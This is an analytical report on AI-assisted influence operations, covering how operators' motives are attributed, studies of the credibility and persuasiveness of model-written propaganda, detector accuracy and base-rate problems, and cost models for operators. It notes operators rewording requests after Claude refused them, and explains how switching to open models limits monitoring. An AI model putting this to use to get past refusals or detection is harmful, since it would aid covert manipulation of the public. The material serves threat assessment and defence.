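Users are often franker in prompts than in posts, because they are giving instructions and not addressing the audience. People in the first group wrote in Chinese and asked for comments in the voices of various Americans. The second group wanted cartoons that showed President Trump but never China or Xi Jinping. One of its users described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and asked for content that would benefit China. Prompts can also be misleading. When Claude refused some requests from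 the Malaysian platform's operators, they negotiated blander wording for the same work.

Internal documents can reveal an employer. The first group asked ChatGPT to edit its work reports, and one member uploaded a paper on the team's objectives and strategy. OpenAI concluded that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. This too was influence for hire, sold by a company to political clients.

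The group's full range of targets narrows the possible motives further. Many Americans sincerely object to data centres, and a rival business might want to stir them up, but neither would have any reason to ask ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", as this group did. The Chinese government has a reason to want both, so the combination is much better evidence of motive than the comments on electricity alone, which accompanied links to genuine news reports.

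Investigators seldom see payments. Anthropic had evidence of payment in the operation it linked to the United Arab Emirates, whose operator funded the network that spread the material. But payment does not prove that the motive was money. Users in an operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement in exile, kept writing "per our contract", and at least four of them worked for the movement's official media. They apparently had jobs, but the jobs had a political purpose.

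In the June report, timing is suggestive evidence of motive at best. From late 2025, fake X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed its users' data. OpenAI notes that the campaign coincided with a sharp rise in trade tension and followed a Communist Party meeting that made AI an industrial priority. It compares the campaign with earlier ones against foreign rare-earth companies, which followed a Chinese plan that gave that industry similar importance. The parallel is reasonable, but China and the United States clash over technology so often that almost any campaign would follow some announcement.

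OpenAI was also investigating an attack on itself. None of the accounts making the false claim appeared to have posted text from its models, so the company connected them to the ChatGPT users through reposts and other shared behaviour on X.

In Veles, timing was better evidence of motive. Arsov told Truthmeter that the sites kept running at full speed after the 2016 election and stopped in 2018, when Facebook ended the method they used to promote content. He has an interest in presenting himself as an entrepreneur, but archived pages show pro-Trump posts on his site in 2017 and 2018. Operators who cared only about getting Trump elected would have had less reason to continue.

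Interviews have their own bias because people in Veles could profit from a good story. Arsov claims that foreign television crews paid residents up to several hundred dollars or euros to say what the crews wanted to hear. One resident demanded sexual favours or €5,000 for an interview, and Hughes ended her fieldwork early. Ceselkoski, who markets himself as the man who helped Trump win, has reason to play down anyone else's part.

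### Where they decline to attribute

Developers often do not name the client behind an operation or explain the operators' choices. OpenAI thought that the second Chinese group in its report served the interests of the Communist Party, partly because the users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but it could not say which institution they belonged to. It also could not determine why either group had used American models to attack American AI policy, when China's larger covert programme favoured Chinese open models. One possible explanation is that contractors paid by the post use whatever tool is convenient, but the report does not test this.

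The people named in the case of the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel, have responded. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that accounts very likely run from Russia used ChatGPT to promote the institute. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and asked the model to hide any sign of that language. The institute's website called Germany's former "traffic light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site also had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

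The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's reporters found that its list of authors included a woman who didn't know it was using her name, and experts who had died before the institute existed. These findings support OpenAI's account of the website, but not necessarily its account of who was behind it. Some real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI declined to say how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

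### What a motive predicts

Motives should predict behaviour if they matter to a threat model. People who seek advertising income should care about volume, and some evidence suggests they do. In the data from Marchal and colleagues, automating or scaling up content accounts for 14 of the 51 tactics used for profit but only 5 of the 66 used to manipulate opinion. People trying to change opinions relied more on impersonation and falsified evidence, where a single convincing recording may be enough.

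Synthetic text fits this pattern less neatly. The Kenyan operator and the Chinese groups ordered political comments in bulk, whereas the Russians behind the Burke Institute put more work into borrowing authority than into the number of posts. The amount of text needed depends on the political aim, since faking a crowd takes many more voices than faking a respectable-looking expert body.

A firm that sells influence campaigns can have different interests from its clients. A client wants to change minds but may be unable to measure that, so the firm has an incentive to deliver things that are easy to count. The LKM sites produced thousands of articles that hardly anyone seems to have read. The Malaysian platform had dashboards showing views and likes for each target, including figures in the millions for one senior official, and let the user set how many artificial views a target should receive.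 Anthropic could not verify the numbers. A firm may profit even if its campaigns change no minds, so its survival is poor evidence that they work.

Motive also affects how much exposure an operator can tolerate. The early site owners in Veles registered their domains without hiding their details, and Ceselkoski used the publicity to advertise his course. Someone seeking status may want to be found out. By contrast, the Emirati operation's internal reports described its network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset", and exposure would destroy that independence. Secrecy can also matter to people who only want money if a platform might cut off their income. One man in Veles told Hughes that his family could lose its livelihood if anyone identified him.

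Targets differ for similar reasons. Advertising income depends on who the readers are, and according to Truthmeter, a click from an American user was worth four times as much as one from elsewhere. That made American conservatives an attractive audience for people in Veles who had no stake in American elections. A political actor will spend money targeting people who are worth nothing to an advertiser, such as one dissident's followers or the 18 members of the European Parliament whom the Emirati operator profiled.

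Differences in motive are clearest when someone tries to stop the operation. Google removed the Veles sites from its advertising programme, and Facebook deleted their pages. For many operators, this pushed v, the value of each success in the first section's formula n × (p × v − c), towards zero. Most left American politics and looked for another product. By 2021 the domain of Arsov's first site carried gambling content. Radio Free Europe later found 69 online profiles selling souvenir "Trump Cards" to the former president's supporters, and 45 of the sellers were in Veles. Arsov, who did have political convictions, emailed Ted Cruz's office to complain about the censorship of conservatives but received no reply.

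A chatbot ban affects a firm with clients differently, because the clients can keep paying it. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier and that looked like the work of a marketing company. By then the operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Commercial actors can thus be as persistent as political ones if a ban doesn't cut off their income.

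### Is chaos a motive or a gap in the evidence?

The wish to create chaos has the least support of the three motives on the 2019 list. Marchal and colleagues labelled two uses "subversion", but these had little to do with chaos. One corresponds to a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures for AI training, and the other to a chatbot offered to people who wanted uncensored answers. That leaves one of the 249 uses of a tactic, labelled "civil unrest". None of the nine influence operations Anthropic reported appears to have had chaos as its ultimate purpose.

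"Chaos" may therefore often be a name for cases that nobody has yet explained. If Anthropic had seen only the LKM articles, which slanted the same event to the left in one country and to the right in another, an analyst could easily have concluded that somebody wanted to set people against each other. Once Anthropic had traced the sites to an advertising agency, money was the better explanation. A government may also spread confusion deliberately, but usually as a way to weaken an opponent, which is a political motive.

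Some people do cause harm for fun. The trolls in Data & Society's report said that they acted for the lulz, and the users who taught Microsoft's Tay to be offensive had no obvious financial or political aim. But joking can be a cover. In a passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Report on media manipulation* (2017), Marwick and Lewis explain that successful trolls keep their audience unsure whether they are serious, and that "determining intent is often impossible" when the participants are anonymous. An assessor should therefore keep chaos on the list of possible motives, but record the motive as "unclear" unless there is some positive sign of it, such as a boast to friends.

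### Selected cases, and the argument for ignoring motive

The mix of motives in threat reports depends on which cases developers choose to publish, and Anthropic chose its most notable ones. OpenAI presents its June report as part of a mission to stop authoritarian governments from abusing AI, so a Chinese campaign against data centres was a natural choice. Someone who used ChatGPT to write 10,000 product reviews would have been less likely to appear, and a domestic political consultant might be an awkward subject for an American company. Counting the published cases is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how common each motive is.

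The data from Marchal and colleagues do not solve this problem, because they come from news reports and journalists also prefer striking cases. The team acknowledges that covert operations and less visible harms may be missing. Selected cases can still establish that something happens at all. One well-documented firm that sells election manipulation is enough to show that such firms exist. Outside evidence helps with individual cases. Fortune made inquiries about the Burke Institute, and investigators from the project All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the Russian operation in the Central African Republic.

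A more practical objection is that a developer doesn't need to know the motive to enforce its rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". Anthropic removed the Kenyan account without learning who, if anyone, had paid for the posts. Faking public support broke the rules whether it was for a minister or a shop. Rules about behaviour also spare the developer from judging people's politics, and users can't evade them as easily by claiming to be joking.

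That argument is sound for the decision to close an account, but what to do afterwards still depends on motive. Withdrawing advertising worked in Veles because advertising paid for the sites, but it would have no effect on a provincial government in China. If a firm is working for hire, closing its accounts may only send it to another supplier, so exposing the client could do more good. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no misuse of it to observe yet, so it has to predict who would want to use the model, for what purpose, and how good the writing would need to be.

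## Whether the text is good enough: credible, persuasive, hard to detect

"Good enough" covers three properties that threat assessments often treat as one. A text is credible if readers think its source is trustworthy or its claims are true. It is persuasive if it changes what they think or do. It is hard to detect if neither readers nor software can identify it as machine-written.

In the invented town with the new water supplier, a language model could write texts that have only one of these properties:

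- A notice, labelled as machine-written, accurately lists the supplier's test results. Residents trust the figures, but nobody's opinion of the council changes.
- A campaign chatbot opens with a statement that it is a program run by the opposition party. Residents distrust it, yet some change their minds after reading its arguments.
- A misspelt rant blames the water on the mayor's cousin. Everyone assumes that a person wrote it, and nobody believes it.

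An agency that posts 300 complaints needs them to look like the work of 300 different people, even if each one is weak. A party that campaigns openly doesn't need to hide who wrote its text, but the text has to persuade. So a test of one property can't show whether the text is good enough for an operator who needs another.

### Credibility: GPT-2 and Grover

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, who were OpenAI's research partners, ran the best-known early test of credibility. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, let it write the rest, and asked people to judge the finished article. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that 72% of one cohort found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real Times articles. The company cited this result as a reason for more caution about releasing models.

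Solaiman and colleagues describe a test in which each of three sizes of GPT-2 wrote 20 articles, and researchers kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the smallest model's articles credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the result for real articles. Because the researchers selected the samples, the test resembles the work of a propagandist who has time to read everything before posting, but it is a poor guide to what a spammer would post unread.

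Kreps and McCain then replaced the person who picked the texts with a script that removed common faults, and scored clarity, accuracy and believability separately. The larger models differed from the smaller ones mainly in accuracy, which mattered less to readers than believability. Many people who noticed a mistake explained it away because the story seemed plausible.

Zellers and colleagues tested Grover, their news-writing model, against propaganda. They hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 100 articles in each of four categories, with three raters per article. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, their average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Its imitations of reputable news scored lower than real articles from reputable outlets.

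The raters judged whether an article *read* as if it came from a trustworthy source, which favours polished style. Propaganda sites are also a low standard for comparison. Grover's versions matched their headlines less closely than the originals did (2.64 against 2.85 out of 3), so a propagandist might get a more respectable article that made the intended point less clearly.

### Can readers tell who wrote it?

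In 2020 OpenAI's researchers tested whether people could distinguish GPT-3's news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines and subheadings from newser.com and had models of eight sizes write articles of about 200 words to match. A program chose the outputs, so nobody could pick the best. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and synthetic articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one.

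Readers correctly judged whether a model had written an article 86% of the time when the model was deliberately bad, 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3, and 52% for the largest. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. Results varied a lot between articles: only 12% of readers who gave an opinion correctly identified GPT-3's story about a split in the United Methodist Church. The easiest article to identify, at 61%, was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo and contained a quotation that kept repeating itself.

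The experiment shows that GPT-3 could pass as a human writer of short news items, a fairly formulaic genre, even when readers were trying to spot machine-written text. The researchers did not ask whether readers believed the stories.

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain extended this kind of test to the different stages of a disinformation campaign. They had 13 models released between 2019 and 2024 write news items, account profiles, posts and replies about a false election date or an invented scandal involving a member of parliament. Each of the 2,340 participants compared one model's work with human writing, seeing 15 items by the model and 15 by people at every stage.

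Participants judged the text to be human-written more than half the time for 9 of the 13 models. Llama 3, an open model, scored highest at 62%, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro reached 59%. Both scored higher than the human writers, which can happen because people who know that some of the text is synthetic also suspect genuine writing. The average was lowest, at 44%, when Londoners judged the posts about a local election date. Local knowledge may have helped them, but some models also refused the request, which revealed that the text was synthetic.

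Fine-tuning can make synthetic text even harder for readers to detect. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), readers correctly identified the source of tweets 61.2% of the time for an ordinary model and 53.9% of the time for a fine-tuned one.

We cannot tell from this how many people would have believed the false election date. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Spitale and others, that tested whether people believed tweets as well as whether they could tell if a human or an AI had written them. Its 697 participants could not distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets as false when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89, against 0.92 for false tweets written by people.

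### Persuasion by one article

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured persuasion directly. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults how far they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

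Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the intended claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read an article by GPT-3 and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda. Agreement for GPT-3 rose to 45.6% after excluding two of its 18 articles that failed to make the claim, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for the originals.

Better instructions, combined with the best of the three articles on each topic, raised agreement to 52.7%. This figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 is, because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles. An operator would have to guess which articles would work, or test them on readers first.

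Only 38.7% of respondents considered the original propaganda trustworthy, but reading it nearly doubled agreement with its claims, so persuasion didn't require much credibility here. The conditions favoured persuasion, though. Several claims were obscure, so people knew little that might contradict what they had just read. The survey also gave them the articles, so they didn't have to find them or choose to finish them.

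Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared articles from before and after a working propaganda site adopted AI. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it copied other outlets' stories almost word for word, and afterwards it used a model to rewrite them. The researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, to 880 American adults recruited online. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The later articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

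### Persuasion in conversation

Language models can also reply to readers. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes.

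The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9. A month after talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people retained 36% to 42% of the change.

Conversation itself accounted for part of the effect. Dialogue was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Those figures imply an effect of about seven points for the message alone, which is a better estimate for mass-produced posts than the headline result.

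Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but this made the claims less reliable. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to argue from information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than one point. With extra training, a small open model became at least as persuasive as GPT-4o was in August 2024.

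Later experiments compared models with human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le tested 12,988 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). On immigration, the models moved views by an average of 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most, so it is a weak benchmark for human persuasion.

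In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against stronger opponents. The models were more persuasive than ordinary people by 8.2 points and than elite debaters, including world champions, by 4.6, although the debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters fell to zero.

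The models gained that advantage by fitting more information into each reply. An operator who posts short comments, such as 50 words under a news story, loses most of it because there is no room for the extra information. Someone running thousands of private conversations could still benefit.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. Conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not those that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An assessor who measures only attitudes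 could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise sympathisers. These participants, too, were paid, and signing a petition takes little effort.

### When people choose the conversation

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conversations where people chose the subject themselves. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to hold at least ten conversations a week with it, about anything they liked. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation.

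After eight weeks, views had moved by about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question (0.034 standard deviations). In a comparison group, a single conversation that openly argued the case moved views by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations).

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the message, even after the researchers added features to prompt more talk about the economy. The estimated effect was still only 0.068 among those who encountered it because of the experiment. The covert passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open argument.

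The experiment imitates a company that secretly steers its own chatbot, so it tests posts from fake accounts only indirectly. It covered one issue and used deliberately restrained instructions. Even so, a comment that someone scrolls past is more like a passing mention than a nine-minute debate.

The open argument is also good evidence that persuasion doesn't depend on concealment, because the chatbot persuaded participants who could see that it was trying to. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Labels may still help against astroturfing, because 300 supposed residents no longer look like a crowd when all their messages are labeled as machine-written.

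### How detectors work

A detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Solaiman and colleagues described three approaches in 2019.

The simplest detector counts words and pairs of words and learns which patterns are more common in synthetic text. When the models could generate any word, OpenAI's version was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2 but only 74% on text from the largest. Its accuracy rose to between 93% and 97% when the models were limited to the 40 most likely words at each step.

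A different method needs no new training. It uses a language model to work out how predictable each word is from the words before it, and then averages the result:

score = [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)] / N

A detector can score a text using the same word probabilities that a model uses to write. Models favour likely words, so a high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. OpenAI's simple test of this kind, based on total probability, reached 83% to 85% accuracy. The weakness of this method is that some people also write predictably.

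The most accurate detectors are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples of human and synthetic text. OpenAI claimed about 95% accuracy for a detector of this type on text from the full GPT-2. Grover, adapted in the same way, identified its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best detectors built on other models reached 73%. Zellers and colleagues cited this as a reason to publish models like Grover.

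OpenAI measured the 95% accuracy on equal numbers of real and synthetic texts, each several hundred words long. Accuracy fell below 90% on passages shorter than about 70 words, which would include most social media posts. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell to 76% for a detector that had not been trained on the new version's output. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that later evaluations of the GPT-2 detector found much lower accuracy than OpenAI had claimed, and that OpenAI released newer detectors but later withdrew them.

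### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Even a detector that performs as advertised may be of little use where synthetic text is rare. Suppose that it catches 95% of synthetic posts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and that 1% of the posts on a platform are synthetic. For every 10,000 posts, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 95 | 5 | 100 |
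| Human | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Of the 293 flags, 198 are false, or about two in three. A platform that deleted every flagged post would silence twice as many people as machines. In general, the share of flags that are right is

s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

where s is the share of synthetic posts that the detector catches, f the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, and b the base rate, meaning the share of all posts that are synthetic. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through a similar case with student essays. With a 5% rate of false alarms, only about 16% of flags are right when 1% of the essays are synthetic, but 95% are right when half of them are.

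Reducing false alarms therefore matters more than catching the last few synthetic posts. If the false-positive rate f falls from 2% to 0.1% in the example, the detector makes about 10 false flags and 95 correct ones. OpenAI recognized this problem in 2019, estimating that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99% and that existing methods achieved accuracy in the low to mid-90s.

### Detectors and current models

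Detection of longer synthetic texts has improved as language models have improved, and the strongest models are now good detectors themselves. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether a model could tell if a person or an AI had written a document, and which of them had supplied its ideas. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of documents and GPT-5.2, from 2025, for 59%. Current leading models get both right for 91% and almost never mistake human writing for AI writing. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared 15 models and also found that most of the newest ones rarely missed AI text or flagged human text as AI-generated.

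Commercial detectors have improved too. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models. But 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate that would matter in practice. A detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them. On a platform where 1% of posts were synthetic, most of that detector's flags would be wrong.

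Larger samples of writing from before capable models existed give a better estimate of how often detectors raise false alarms, since any flag on such writing must be a mistake. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied two detectors to 1.77 million English pages from that period. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of them, about 0.3%, which is almost exactly the number expected if their errors were unrelated. Requiring two detectors to agree can therefore eliminate many false alarms, but it also misses some synthetic text that a single detector would catch.

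Detection results still depend heavily on the detector, its settings and the writer. *Style as a Confound* (2026) found false-alarm rates from 0.2% to 100% on academic papers from 2018 to 2022. The worst detectors relied on how predictable the words were, which often counts against people writing in a second language. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram raised very few false alarms on essays written before ChatGPT, but many more if "mixed" verdicts counted as AI.

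Short synthetic posts, which many influence operations produce, remain hard to detect. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested detectors on social media posts about disasters. One detector, built for social media, flagged 39.0% of synthetic posts and 37.8% of human ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Another flagged only 1.8% of synthetic posts and 1.4% of human ones, so it made few false accusations but missed nearly all the synthetic posts.

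A detector that misses nearly all synthetic text can still help expose a network if it almost never flags human writing. The Middlebury researchers who fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts noticed this when they ran the results through Grover, which recognised only a small percentage of them as synthetic but made almost no mistakes on human writing. A hypothetical detector that flags 2% of synthetic posts and 0.1% of human ones should raise about 20 flags in 1,000 posts from a group of linked accounts if a model wrote them all, but only about one if people did. An investigator can therefore learn a good deal from the total without relying on any single flag.

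Even when a detector correctly identifies who wrote a text, it doesn't show whether the text is deceptive. A shopkeeper may have used a model to correct his grammar. As honest use of models spreads, more flags will be right about authorship, but a smaller share of them may point to deception. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected platforms to rely on metadata, such as how quickly an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address, and which accounts are connected. Those signals can also expose a campaign that people wrote without a model.

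## What cheap text saves an operator

People ran spam and propaganda campaigns long before language models existed, so much of the worry about models is really about cost. The usual argument has four premises:

- Writing is a large part of what a campaign costs.
- Language models make writing much cheaper.
- Operators respond by producing more text.
- More text does more harm.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A model might make writing almost free for someone who already spends almost nothing on it, or an operator might keep the savings. The claim that models make writing cheaper has the best support, and simple arithmetic can do much to test it.

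### The cost of a usable post

An operator who uses a model pays to generate each output, pays somebody to read it, and then throws some of the outputs away. Let g be the cost of generating an output, r the cost of reviewing it, and p the usable share, meaning the fraction of outputs that the operator can post after review. One usable post takes 1/p outputs on average, so it costs

(g + r) / p

If a human writer costs w per post, the model is cheaper when

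p > (g + r) / w

Suppose a writer costs $1.50 per post, a reviewer costs 15 cents per output, and generation costs almost nothing. The operator then breaks even if 10% of the model's outputs are usable, because reviewing ten outputs to find one good post costs $1.50, the same as paying the writer.

| Usable share | Outputs to read per post | Cost per post | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $3.00 | None; twice the writer's price |
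| 10% | 10 | $1.50 | None |
| 25% | 4 | $0.60 | 60% |
| 50% | 2 | $0.30 | 80% |
| 100% | 1 | $0.15 | 90% |

Raising the share of usable posts from 10% to 25% saves an operator 90 cents a post, but raising it from 50% to 100% saves only another 15 cents. A mediocre model therefore gives an operator most of the savings, and a much better one adds little unless it lets the operator stop reviewing posts.

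The example assumes that people review ten times as fast as they write. If they are only twice as fast, r is 75 cents and the break-even share is 50%. Goldstein and colleagues express the same condition in terms of speed. If a fifth of the outputs are usable, the operator breaks even when a person can read five posts in the time it takes to write one.

### Musser's estimates

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses real wages in a model of this kind. From job advertisements and press reports about Russia's Internet Research Agency and a group apparently linked to it, Musser took hourly pay of $1.41 to $9.53 and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a human-written post would cost between 6 cents and $1.91, averaging 44 cents. Generating a short post with a language model would cost at most 2.4 cents. Musser had no data on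 how fast propagandists review text, so the estimate that they review 2 to 10 times as fast as they write comes from studies of programmers using AI suggestions.

Nobody knows where in these ranges a real operation falls, so Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values and calculated the result for each. On average, the model became cheaper than human writers once 25% of its output was usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. If 75% of the output were usable, an operator who posted 10 million tweets would save about $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

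Lower prices for running models would hardly change the break-even share. Averaged over Musser's ranges, that share is about 25%, of which the reviewer's time accounts for about 20 percentage points and the price of generation for only about 4. Free generation would lower it to roughly 20%.

Three million dollars is also a modest sum for a government. Musser estimates from the data Twitter published on state-linked campaigns through 2021 that only Serbia's, Saudi Arabia's and Turkey's accounts had each posted more than 10 million tweets in total. The data had long gaps, so the true totals were probably higher.

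Cost per post doesn't measure improvements in quality. Copied text and clumsy translation have exposed many campaigns, and a model helps an operator avoid both. Anthropic judges uplift in cyberattacks by speed, scale and depth, but cost per post doesn't measure depth.

### When the operator can switch to an open model

A developer who monitors a service can raise the operator's costs by closing accounts. Musser assumed that replacing a closed account takes a worker between half an hour and two hours, at an average cost of $6.84. If human writing is the only alternative and 75% of outputs are usable, the developer has to detect misuse in about 4% of outputs to make the operator give up on the model. A detection rate below 0.1% makes almost no difference.

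Open weights limit how much monitoring can raise an operator's costs. If the operator with the 15-cent reviewer can use every output of a monitored model but only 90% of an open model's outputs, a post costs 15 cents with the monitored model and 16.7 cents with the open one. Monitoring can then add at most 1.7 cents per post before the operator switches to the open model. Without the open model, monitoring could add up to $1.35 per post before human writers became cheaper.

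Musser estimates that, over 10 million tweets, ideal monitoring could cost an operator up to about $3.5 million if no open model existed. That maximum falls below $250,000 if an open model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one and more than half of each model's outputs are usable. Training a model to refuse requests also raises the cost of a post, because fewer outputs are usable, but only up to the point where another model is cheaper.

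Setting up an open model also costs money, so an operator running a small campaign may still prefer a commercial service. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator spends $600 fine-tuning an open model to match a service that detects 0.1% of outputs. The open model becomes cheaper after roughly 130,000 outputs. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million would make sense only above about 410 million outputs, so even governments have little financial reason to do it.

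On this reasoning, large operators should have moved to open models by now. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion because relying on another company's computers makes a covert operation easier to discover. Some operators seem to have moved. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from CopyCop, a network of websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Russian stories. Their tests supported an earlier attribution of the text to Llama 3, a family of open models, and suggested that the operators had also used models from the French company Mistral.

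Other operators, including state-backed ones, have kept using ChatGPT and Claude and lost their accounts. Musser anticipated this, suggesting that propagandists may choose whatever is easiest to adopt even when it costs more. Monitoring may therefore deter more people than the cost model predicts. It also gives investigators evidence about who is behind a campaign, a benefit that cost-per-post estimates leave out.

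### Does somebody still have to read every post?

OpenAI's researchers argued in 2020 that even a 1% rate of gibberish would oblige an operator to keep a human reviewer. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much damage a bad post does. If d is the cost of that damage, and a reviewer catches every fault, reviewing pays only when

r < (1 − p) × d

If a reviewer costs 15 cents per output and 1% of outputs are faulty, review saves money only when a faulty output would cost the operator more than $15. If only one output in a thousand is faulty, the threshold rises to $150. One garbled message is unlikely to cost a spammer that much, but it could ruin a false identity that took months to build.

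The French CopyCop articles suggest that some operators have stopped reading what they publish. Icard and colleagues found apparent leftovers from the writing process in 238 of them (9%), across 50 of the 84 websites. One article included a ten-point checklist, in English, of its rewriting instructions, with notes on how the text condemned President Macron and praised Vladimir Putin. Elsewhere, the supposed journalist claimed to be an expert with more than 30 years of experience.

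The 9% is a rough figure because Icard and colleagues used another language model to find the leftovers, many came from a single website, and some of the stray English, such as an invitation to subscribe, could have come from a web template. But almost any reader would have noticed the checklist, so either nobody read the article before it went online or nobody cared enough to remove it.

Software can also do part of the reviewer's job. Wack and colleagues found that the operators of DC Weekly, the Russian-run news site, had a model score other outlets' articles for importance, presumably to help decide which to rewrite. The operators also left some of the model's notes in published articles. The operator in Bangladesh went further and ran an almost unsupervised system.

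Operators also have a financial reason to cut back on human review. Williams and colleagues estimated that buying ten articles a day from a Chinese content service would cost about $4,500 a month. Generating the same number would cost 30 cents with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, or $9 with Llama 3 on a rented computer. These figures exclude the cost of review. If a worker earning $5.47 an hour, the midpoint of Musser's range, spent five minutes on each article, reading a month's output would cost about $137, more than 450 times the Gemini bill.

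Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so generating text was already a trivial expense before the current models arrived. Most of the remaining savings are in the time someone spends reading the output. The argument about GPT-3 therefore still applies to operators who can't risk a blunder, since they have to limit their output to what somebody can check. Operators who can tolerate visible mistakes, even in as many as one article in eleven, no longer face that limit.

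### How much of the budget is writing?

Cheaper writing lowers the cost of a campaign only in proportion to writing's share of the budget. If writing accounts for 20% of the budget and a model cuts its cost by 70%, the total falls by 0.20 × 0.70, or 14%. A $100,000 campaign would then cost $86,000, and the original budget would pay for a campaign about 16% larger. If the writing were free, the operator would save $20,000 at most.

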